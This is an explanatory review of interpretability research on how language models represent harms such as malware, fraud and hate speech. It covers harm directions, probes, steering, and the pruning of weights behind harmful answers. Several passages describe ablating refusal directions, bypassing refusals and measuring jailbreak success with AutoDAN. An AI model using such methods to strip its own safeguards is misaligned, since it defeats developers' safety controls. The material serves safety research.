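# Are different harms represented separately inside language models, or entangled together?

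## What it means for a harm to be represented separately

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train most of these models to decline requests that would help someone do harm, such as requests involving malware, fraud, hate speech, violence or self-harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, ask how a model represents these different harms. It may have a separate representation for each kind of harm, or a single one for all of them. It may also have no representation of harm itself, only general knowledge that it uses for both harmful and harmless tasks.

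In practice, the question is whether weakening a model's ability to write malware also changes how it handles hate speech or makes it worse at ordinary coding. AI companies already face the problem with ordinary coding. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, experimented during the training of Claude Opus 4.7 with ways to reduce cyberattack skills more than other skills, while the model improved on its predecessor at software engineering. For Claude Opus 5, the company deliberately avoided training on cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved at them substantially because it had become more capable in general. It came close to the stronger Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but stayed far behind it at turning them into attacks. Some dangerous cyber skills evidently come with general ability more than others do. These are observations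 of behaviour, and explaining them requires looking at the numbers inside the model.

### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, each list has 4,096 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most work on harm looks at the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of this stream, where later layers read them.

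A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The usual recipe for a harm direction is the difference of means. One collects harmful prompts and harmless ones, records the activation x at the same layer and token position for each, and subtracts:

v = (average of x over harmful prompts) − (average of x over harmless prompts)

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of harm, using 100 pairs of prompts per category. Each pair matches a harmful prompt with a harmless one of nearly the same wording, such as a request for a file-deleting virus and a request for a backup tool. The harmless prompts are the harmless baseline, and the direction depends on them as much as on the harmful prompts.

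Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers also use it to measure how closely an activation lines up with a direction. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts had cosines near zero with the harm direction over roughly the first eight layers. The values rose steadily through the middle layers and passed about 0.4 near the end. For harmless prompts, they stayed around zero throughout.

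All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many concepts that fit the hypothesis and several that do not. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A kind of harm may not be a direction either, but researchers often assume it is one because linear tools are simple.

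A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, σ(w·x + b). In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each narrow kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. The weights w also form a direction, so probing is a second way of finding one. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the property it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on games of Othello, where probes for black and white stones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for the current player's stones and the opponent's reached 99%. Likewise, a harm category that seems natural to people may not be the one a model uses to sort its inputs.

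Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activation x while the model runs, giving x′ = x + αv. Park and colleagues steered with harm-related directions on harmless requests and counted how often the model then answered that the request could cause harm. Ablation removes a direction from the activation to test what depends on it. For a direction u of length 1, the result is x′ = x − (x·u)u, which has no component along u. Shah and colleagues ablated each of their probes' directions and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were also accurate, so removing one direction had not removed the information.

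Researchers can look for concepts without naming them in advance by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a very large set of features by reconstructing each activation from a combination of just a few of them. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model tended to write about the bridge.

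### Four senses of "separate"

"Separate" can have at least four meanings here, and papers on harm do not always make clear which meaning applies. Two harms are decodable if a probe can tell them apart. They are distinct in direction if their vectors point different ways. They are independent if intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. A harm is cleanly removable if engineers can remove it without making the model worse at benign tasks. Evidence for one of these properties does not establish the next.

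A probe can tell two harms apart even when their directions are nearly the same. Suppose a model has only three coordinates, and harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), requests about violence (5, 1, 0) and requests about fraud (5, 0, 1). Because the harmless average is zero, the last two points are also the difference-of-means directions for violence and fraud. Their dot product is 25 and each has length √26, so their cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. Yet a probe that subtracts the third coordinate from the second gives +1 for the average violence request and −1 for the average fraud request, and it classifies prompts correctly as long as they stay close to their averages.

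Removing the first coordinate, which the two harms share, leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. The cosine between the same two points is therefore 0.96 if we compare the whole directions and 0 if we first remove the part they share.

In a real model, the common part isn't a known coordinate, so it has to be estimated. Park and colleagues do this by pooling harmful prompts from all categories into one general harm direction. They then subtract from each category's direction the part that lies along the general one. The remainder is the category residual, r = v − (v·g)g, where v is the category's direction and g is the general direction scaled to length 1. Applied to the toy model, this method gives yet another answer. The pooled direction is (5, ½, ½), and the residuals are (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), which are exact opposites with a cosine of −1. This result comes from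 the arithmetic rather than from anything about violence or fraud, because the residuals always sum to zero when the general direction is the plain average of the category directions. Two residuals must therefore be opposite, and among 11 of equal length the average pair has a cosine of −0.1.

The harmless baseline matters just as much. Suppose the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones closely in topic and form, so that their average is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting this average gives the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.5, although the activations for violence and fraud have not changed. A high cosine between two harms in a published paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

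A further weakness of decodability is that a probe can succeed by reading a direction that the model does not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the early probing literature as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and urge care about what to infer from its presence. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) measured how wide the gap can be between what a probe reads and what the model uses. They trained probes to read people's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations, then tested each probe's direction by changing the activations along it. For example, they took the activation for someone born in the 1920s, replaced its component along the direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match.

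Of the directions the researchers compared, an ordinary least-squares probe recovered the birth year most accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the birth years have variance 1. But after the transplant, the model's prediction was as far from the target decade as with no intervention, with a squared error of 13.7. A ridge probe, whose training penalises large weights, recovered the year less accurately (0.25) but reduced the transplant error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction the researchers had fitted purely for its causal effect.

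Least squares fails this way because, along each principal direction of the data, it sets the weight to the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. Where the activations barely vary, the divisor is tiny, so a slight chance correlation produces a very large weight. The ridge penalty keeps the divisor from getting too small. Harm probes can fail in the same way as probes for birth years, especially when there is little data. Shah and colleagues had ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm and ten harmless ones to compare them with. The difference of means seems less prone to this failure. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, it classified about as well as logistic regression and found directions with more influence on the model's output.

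Finding that two harms have nearly perpendicular directions is less informative than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. Later layers can also combine directions that are perpendicular at an earlier layer. In the toy model, suppose the tendency to decline depends on the sum of the second and third coordinates. Pushing a fraud prompt along (0, 1, 0), the remainder for violence, then raises that sum and so affects the response to fraud.

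Something similar happens in real models. Park and colleagues took category residuals, which are constructed to be at right angles to general harm, and added them to the activations of harmless prompts at a single layer. In later layers, the activations still lined up more closely with general harm, and most residuals had a larger effect than random directions that were also at right angles to it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) studied directions that control whether a model refuses, and found that intervening on either of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The paper proposes a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass only if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the other is present throughout the network.

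The most systematic test used concepts other than harms. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated by the standard correlational measures. Most responded to a single concept, though it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. They then steered the top feature for each concept and measured how much the other concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the summed changes in the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across SAE types and models, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended effect, although a few features were much more selective.

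When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of steering each alone, so the features did not interfere with one another in any complicated way. Each feature affected several concepts by itself. Two kinds of harm have much more in common than tense and subject area do, so it would be surprising if the harms were easier to change one at a time.

Even if harms were represented fully independently of one another, removing one could still damage the model's harmless abilities. An edit might remove malware skills, leave fraud and hate speech unchanged, and still make the model a worse programmer, because writing malware and writing backup software require much of the same knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports this problem in extending its method from biological to cyber hazards. The training data had to include a set of ordinary security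 documents, because benign knowledge lies closer to the hazardous material in cybersecurity and the model otherwise tended to decline harmless questions.

Whether an edit appears to remove only the targeted knowledge depends a good deal on which other abilities are tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested a method that redirects the activations of Zephyr-7B, an open model, away from hazardous cyber knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. The small drop is encouraging, but a collapse in one subject would barely change such an average. *AGT^AO* (2026), which tested another method on the same model, reports a separate score for computer science. The original model scored 50.0, and one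 competing method reduced this to 15.0. The paper's own method kept it at 51.0, so the loss is avoidable, at least on this test.

### Why directions might overlap

Intervening on one concept may affect others partly because a model has too few dimensions to represent every concept separately. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can get around this limit by letting directions overlap, which it called superposition. The paper left open how far this applies to real networks.

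*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with three concepts, each represented by a direction in a plane. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −½. If one concept is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If all three concepts are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

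Because malware and hate speech seldom occur together, a model could save space by storing them on overlapping directions, even without a shared concept of harm. Editing one would then disturb the other only because of how they are stored. But fitting many directions into a limited space need not produce much overlap. Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, a classical result that gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap in a set of directions. For ten times as many directions as dimensions, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015. Lack of space therefore can't easily explain a cosine like the toy model's 0.96. Either the two harms have something substantial in common, or they differ from the harmless baseline in the same way.

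### Three views

Researchers hold three broad views of what different harms have in common inside a model. The first is that all harms share one mechanism. Shah and colleagues found that their 55 directions lay very nearly along a single line. The second, which Park and colleagues support, is that each harm has its own direction around a shared core, and the part specific to that harm can affect behaviour by itself. The third is that harm cannot be separated from ordinary ability. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no region of activation space specific to unsafe behaviour, and in some comparisons a set of harmful prompts overlapped more with useful prompts than with another set of harmful ones.

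## The view that all harms share one mechanism

The simplest possibility is that a model handles malware, fraud and hate speech through a single mechanism. If so, weakening one harm would weaken them all, and one safeguard could cover harms nobody had thought to list. Shah and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view from activations. Stronger evidence comes from experiments on weights, the numbers a model learns during training and applies to every prompt.

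### Fifty-five probes pointing the same way

Shah and colleagues trained their 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using harmful questions from CategoricalHarmfulQA, which sorts them into narrow subcategories, and harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They worked mainly with the output of attention, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. But each probe had only 20 prompts, and the researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing, so each probe was tested on about two prompts.

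They then measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors take up. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The squared singular values σ₁², σ₂² and so forth give the amount that each direction captures, which Shah and colleagues call energy. The effective rank K is the number of directions it takes to reach a chosen share τ of the total:

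K = smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second to last, a single direction captured at least 95% of the energy of the 55 probes (K = 1 at τ = 0.95), even though the probes covered harms as different as employment scams and racial hate. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, one direction also dominated but captured a smaller share.

The probes also respond to similar words. Shah and colleagues scored every word in 300 prompts from another dataset and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten words. These include "security", but also "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The two probes are evidently detecting the same thing, but it is not obviously harm.

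A common direction would be more convincing if it also controlled behaviour. Shah and colleagues subtracted the dominant direction from the activations in five layers, rescaled the activations to their original length, and gave the model 100 harmful requests. A separate safety classifier judged 89% of responses safe without steering and 100% with strong enough steering, though accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack on refusals, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, however, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering. Directions from Llama's residual stream did not work well either, as the share of safe responses varied erratically with the strength of steering and peaked at about 92%.

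These tests pool all the harmful requests, so they do not show whether steering affected each kind of harm equally. Shah and colleagues also report no comparison with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much of the effect came just from disturbing the model.

Ablation had far less effect than steering. Removing the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, and removing all 55 directions gave the same 91%. With 100 requests, a difference of two responses is well within chance. MMLU accuracy was 55% before ablation, 60% after removing only the dominant direction and 51% after removing all 55. There is no obvious reason why removing a model's representation of harm would raise its accuracy by five points, so differences of this size are probably noise too. If harmful behaviour depended on the dominant direction, we would expect removing it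 to change the model's responses much more.

Shah and colleagues suspect that the ablation missed some of the structure of harm, and their second set of probes supports this. They trained these probes after removing the first set's directions, and accuracy still averaged about 87%. The new directions also lay close to a single line, though less closely than the old ones. In every layer, one direction captured at least 84% but less than 95% of their energy. Harmful and harmless prompts therefore seem to differ in at least two ways that all 55 categories share. This is evidence against a single harm direction, although harms could still share one mechanism that has several dimensions.

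The probes also transferred poorly to new data. The researchers combined them into one classifier, whose output is the highest of the 55 probabilities, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 65% for the attention outputs and 60% for the residual stream, compared with 50% for guessing. With attention outputs, the classifier did well in the middle layers but classified many harmful requests as safe near the first and last layers. A general representation of harm should make it easy to distinguish a request for help with a crime from a mathematics problem.

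### Why a low rank does not merge the harms

Even if the probes had transferred perfectly, an effective rank of 1 would not show that a model treats 55 harms as the same. The earlier toy model, with violence at (5, 1, 0) and fraud at (5, 0, 1), shows why when extended to 55 categories. Each category's average activation has 5 in the first coordinate, 1 in a coordinate unique to that category, and 0 everywhere else. Harmless prompts still average zero.

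Each direction has a squared length of 26, so the total energy is 26 × 55 = 1,430. The best single direction, which points along the average of all 55, captures 25 × 55 + 1 = 1,376 of this, or about 96%, so the effective rank is 1 by the 95% criterion. Every category is still distinguishable, because each has a 1 in a coordinate where all the others have 0. The remaining 4% of the energy is spread equally over 54 other directions, which the effective rank does not count. The toy model does not depend on extreme numbers. With 55 categories, the first direction reaches 95% once the common part is about 4.3 times as long as the part specific to each harm.

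A harmless baseline that all categories share can easily produce a common part of that size. Let hₖ be the average activation for harm k, h̄ the average over all the harms, and b the average for the harmless prompts. The direction for harm k is then

vₖ = hₖ − b = (hₖ − h̄) + (h̄ − b)

The second bracket is the same for every harm. It contains everything that distinguishes the harmful questions as a group from the Alpaca instructions, which may include harmfulness but also subject matter, tone and phrasing as a question rather than an instruction. The same reasoning applies to the 55 trained probes, although their weights are not exactly differences of means, because each probe was trained to separate its questions from the same kind of general instruction.

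In the toy model, we can change the baseline and leave the harms alone:

| Harmless average in the first coordinate | Cosine between two harms | Energy in the first direction | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 96% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 51% | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 2% | 53 |

The harmful activations are identical in all three rows. Only the harmless prompts change, becoming more similar to the harmful ones, and the effective rank rises from 1 to 53.

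Chance also adds to the common part. If harmful and harmless prompts did not differ, and every ten-prompt average had a random error of about the same size, two difference-of-means directions that share a baseline would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both include the baseline's error. Chance alone could not give the first direction 95% of the energy, so the probes evidently reflect a real difference between the two sources of prompts. One could test whether that difference is harm by training 55 probes for harmless subjects, such as chess or gardening, against the same Alpaca prompts. If these also had an effective rank of 1, harm would not explain the low rank.

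Shah and colleagues did not directly test whether the categories are distinguishable, because they did not train probes to tell one harm from another. The closest they came was a clustering analysis in an appendix, where they grouped the 55 weight vectors by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader categories. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance one. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072, so the differences between probes did not follow the dataset's categories. The model may not have such categories, or ten prompts per probe may be too few to reveal them.

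### Removing weights instead of reading activations

A more direct approach is to remove part of the model and see which harms it can still produce. Orgad, Wei and colleagues did this with individual weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (2026), working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with Qwen2.5-Instruct at 14 and 32 billion parameters. They identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers, excluded those that also matter for ordinary tasks, and pruned the rest by setting them to zero.

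To score the weights, they needed harmful answers, which they obtained from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. The loss on an answer is L = −log p(answer | prompt), which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. Each weight W then receives an importance score,

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

averaged over the harmful answers. To a first approximation, setting W to zero changes the loss by −I(W). A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3, for example, has a score of −0.6, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.6 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores thus promote harmful answers, and weights with positive scores hold them back. Researchers who prune networks to make them smaller usually take the absolute value, which mixes the two kinds together. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and removed only weights with strongly negative scores.

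They then scored all the weights a second time, on 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. Here they did use the absolute value, because any weight with a large influence on ordinary tasks is worth protecting. The weights to prune are the set difference:

pruned weights = (top weights for harmful answers) − (top weights for ordinary answers)

The researchers adjusted the two cut-offs to keep factual accuracy as high as possible while bringing harmfulness below a fixed level. The final set contained about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, or about 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

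Orgad and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates answers from 0 to 1 and gives a high score only if the answer both complies with the request and would be useful to someone making it. With refusals bypassed, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness score fell from 0.17 to 0.00, and it lost about four points on each kind of test. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same parts of the network. This had almost no effect on harmfulness or ordinary ability, so the result depends on which weights they removed.

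Pruning the 40,000 weights left two of the three models with a good part of their ability to produce harmful answers. On 150 requests from a different dataset, under the strongest combination of attacks, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 0.46. The pruned 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.13.

Still, a clean removal with so little loss is surprising given *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, which found nothing in the model specific to unsafe behaviour. The two results may be compatible, because that paper looked for whole subspaces, and such a search could easily miss some 40,000 weights scattered across hundreds of matrices.

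### Transfer from one harm to another

The most direct test for a common mechanism is to identify weights using one kind of harm, prune them, and test the model on another kind. Orgad and colleagues ran this experiment using five categories for testing: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. Some requests belong to two categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. To test transfer from malware to privacy, the researchers therefore removed every request that fit both categories from the pruning and test data, and checked both datasets by hand. They ran only pairs that left at least 50 examples for pruning, because pruning with fewer tended to damage the model. Orgad (2026) explained in a talk that this is why some pairs are missing from the results.

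The strongest evidence for a common mechanism is that every testable pair of harms showed substantial transfer in all three models. In Llama, for instance, weights identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech, adult content and physical harm. Malware and hate speech have almost no subject matter in common, so shared knowledge of a topic cannot explain the result.

Transfer between harms is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if pruning makes a model break down on every harmful request, because such a model will show transfer between all pairs of harms, however it represents each one. When asked in the talk why transfer was so much stronger in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Orgad said that this model produced only gibberish in response to harmful requests, while the 32-billion-parameter one stayed more coherent and so scored slightly higher. Both remained coherent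 on harmless questions. Llama tended to give long, repetitive refusals.

The sets of weights pruned for different harms also overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common, for example, have an index of 50/150, or one third. Pairs of harms consistently overlapped more than any harm did with the weights for answering trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. But the sets for two harms were far from identical, and each included weights that the other did not. Harmless how-to guides would also be a stricter comparison than trivia, because a one-line factual answer has little in common with a page of instructions.

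The set difference protects weights that matter for ordinary tasks, but not weights that matter for other harms. A more selective experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would also protect the weights that matter for hate speech and physical harm, prune for malware alone, and test whether the model loses only its ability to produce malware. The transfer results show that pruning for one harm affects the others when their weights are not protected, but they do not show that more selective pruning is impossible.

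If the method could isolate any ability, its success with harm would mean little, so Orgad and colleagues also applied it to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. They found no clean separation. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models. Harmful generation is therefore separable in a way that factual recall is not. Factual recall may be an unusually hard case, though, since nearly every useful answer depends on it, including harmful ones. In the talk, Orgad explicitly did not claim that harm is the only ability with this compact structure.

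### What safety training contributes

To find out where a shared mechanism for harm might come from, Orgad and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. At each stage, they measured how far pruning could reduce harmfulness without lowering accuracy on trivia by more than five percentage points. They did this first under an attack that leaves the model's refusal mechanism in place, and then, for the later stages, with refusal ablated as well.

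| OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), after | Reduction in harmfulness, refusal in place | Reduction, refusal ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation teaches it to favour the better of two answers. After fine-tuning alone, pruning mainly makes the model refuse more, and most of its seemingly strong effect disappears once refusal is removed. After preference optimisation, most of the effect remains without refusal. When the limit on lost accuracy is loosened to ten points, the last two stages reach 94% and 96%, while fine-tuning stays at 39%.

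Other models fit the pattern reasonably well. Under the attack that leaves refusal in place, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in the version without instruction and safety training. With refusal ablated, the reduction was 82% for Llama but only 12% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. The Qwen models are an exception, since pruning reduced harmfulness by over 90% even in their pretrained versions. But these versions already refuse 40% or more of the harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data contained examples of safe behaviour. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, harmful generation was not separable from ordinary ability at all, but separability improved with size up to 32 billion parameters.

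The researchers caution that they did not control the training, so they cannot tell whether preference optimisation causes the separation or whether any further safety training would do the same. Either way, the shared mechanism looks like a product of safety training more than of what the harms have in common in the world, so it might look different in a model that had learned to handle each harm in its own way. A listener at the talk suggested that the mechanism might be spread over more weights in newer models that redirect a harmful request towards a safe one instead of declining it. Orgad guessed that it would stay compact, because the model still has to decide whether to depart from the answer it would otherwise give.

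The pruned weights may also support more than harmful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2% to 70%, and its share of full-length answers fell from 86% to 12%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but the 14-billion-parameter model apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%, which neither had done before pruning. The questions resemble ones that the models have learned to refuse, and the researchers conclude that the mechanism is closely tied to such content.

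This suggests a different reading of the transfer results. The five harms may share weights because safety training taught the model to refuse all five, and those weights may serve to answer requests it normally refuses. To test this, one could train a model to refuse a harmless subject, such as cooking, and then prune the weights it uses to write malware. If it also became worse at writing recipes, the shared mechanism would concern forbidden content rather than harm itself. Under either reading, the mechanism does not cover every kind of bad behaviour, since pruning it only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on one narrow kind.

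### What the pruned models keep

The pruned models lose the ability to write harmful answers but keep much of their understanding of harm. When Orgad and colleagues asked pruned Llama whether requests were harmful, it still identified practically all the harmful ones, but it also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Scores for its explanations of why a request was harmful dropped only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, while those for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 5.0 to 3.9. The researchers had to bypass refusals to get these explanations, because the pruned models otherwise declined nearly every request for one.

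Much of the knowledge needed to cause harm also survives pruning. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of what they had lost, although some of the new answers looked like harmful answers but had no usable content. A shared mechanism in this sense is therefore something models need to turn knowledge into a harmful answer, and the knowledge itself may be organised quite differently.

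The mechanism uses few weights, but they are spread through much of the network. Orgad and colleagues tried pruning only the selected weights within a continuous block of layers. In Llama, they needed a block of 16 of the 32 layers to match the full effect, and every block of eight layers that they tried failed. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers was not enough.

Pruning can show that certain weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. The difference matters a great deal for whether harms are separate. Suppose that a model's ability to produce harm k is the product of two factors,

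aₖ = c × sₖ

where c is common to all harms and sₖ is specific to one. Setting c to zero removes every harm at once, which is roughly what the pruning experiments did. Setting the factor for malware to zero would remove malware and leave hate speech as it was. Both statements are true of the same model, so finding c is no evidence that the specific factors are missing. To look for them, one has to take out the common part first and examine what is left.

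## The view that each harm has its own direction around a shared core

If all harms have a part in common, each may still have a part of its own. The direction for harm k is then a sum,

vₖ = cₖg + rₖ

where g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, cₖ = vₖ·g is how much of it harm k contains, and rₖ is the category residual. On this view, a model represents malware and hate speech as harmful in the same way, but it also represents the difference between them, and that difference affects what it does.

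There is good evidence that models can tell harms apart, and some evidence that the harm-specific residuals affect behaviour. There is much less evidence that changing how a model handles one harm can leave its handling of the others unaffected.

### Telling one harm from another

The probes of Shah and colleagues do not show whether a model distinguishes the harms from one another. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in an appendix to *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a paper mainly about keeping a model's refusals reliable when it picks its words more randomly. They trained linear probes to sort harmful prompts into ten categories. Every prompt was harmful, so the probes could not succeed by detecting what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

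The prompts came from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset in which one prompt can have several labels. The researchers recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. They fitted ridge probes on 10,583 prompts and tested them on 982 others. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from a category scores higher than a random prompt from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

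| Category | Test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 173 | 0.972 |
| Privacy | 99 | 0.963 |
| Criminal planning | 500 | 0.961 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 38 | 0.949 |
| Sexual content | 99 | 0.943 |
| Profanity | 98 | 0.938 |
| Controlled substances | 110 | 0.937 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 62 | 0.918 |
| Violence | 175 | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 151 | 0.889 |

The average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.497 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The self-harm figure comes from only 38 prompts, so it could easily be off by a few hundredths. When a category is rare, a probe can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. On the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, self-harm still scored 0.916, but guns scored 0.700 and harassment 0.639.

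These results make it less likely that models lack such categories altogether, which was one possible reading of Shah and colleagues' clustering. Howard and colleagues trained on about a thousand times as many harmful prompts as Shah and colleagues used for each probe, but they also used a different model and dataset.

It is less clear what the probes detect, and much of the result may come from vocabulary. A prompt about suicide usually contains different words from one about guns, whether or not the model represents the two as different harms. The probes already reached an average AUROC of 0.903 on activations from the first of the model's 28 blocks, so more than nine tenths of their advantage over guessing was present by then. A single block can gather words from the prompt but can do little to work out what they mean together.

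Models seem to separate harmful text by what it does as well as by its subject. *HarmThoughts* (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer and found that different kinds of harmful behaviour in that reasoning correspond to distinct directions in all four models tested.

### Eleven kinds of request to decline

Probes can be accurate even when the harms' directions are nearly identical, as the toy model showed, so the angles between the directions must be measured separately. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured these angles for 11 sets of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. For each set, they took 32 of its requests and 32 harmless ones and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token before the answer. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat,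 and report the angles for Gemma.

Typical cosines between the 11 directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that a model has many refusal directions instead of one. Several of the 11 sets of requests do not represent harms, which weakens the evidence that different harms have separate directions. Four contain requests that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, or need abilities the model lacks, such as transcribing an audio file. Another comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The other six concern safety or content policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice and two general safety sets.

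Averaging the published cosines by group, with XSTest left out, gives a different picture:

| Sets compared | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety or policy sets | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.92 |
| Two sets unrelated to harm | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.72 |

Hate speech and help with crimes are the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.917, or an angle of about 23 degrees. The typical cosine is therefore low mostly because harmful requests differ from other kinds of requests, such as incomplete ones.

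All the sets in the table used the same pool of harmless prompts, which can raise cosines, as it may have done for Shah and colleagues. But the shared pool can't fully explain the cosines between the safety sets, because the incomplete requests used it too, and their direction has a cosine of only 0.13 with one of the general safety directions. The safety sets evidently have something else in common.

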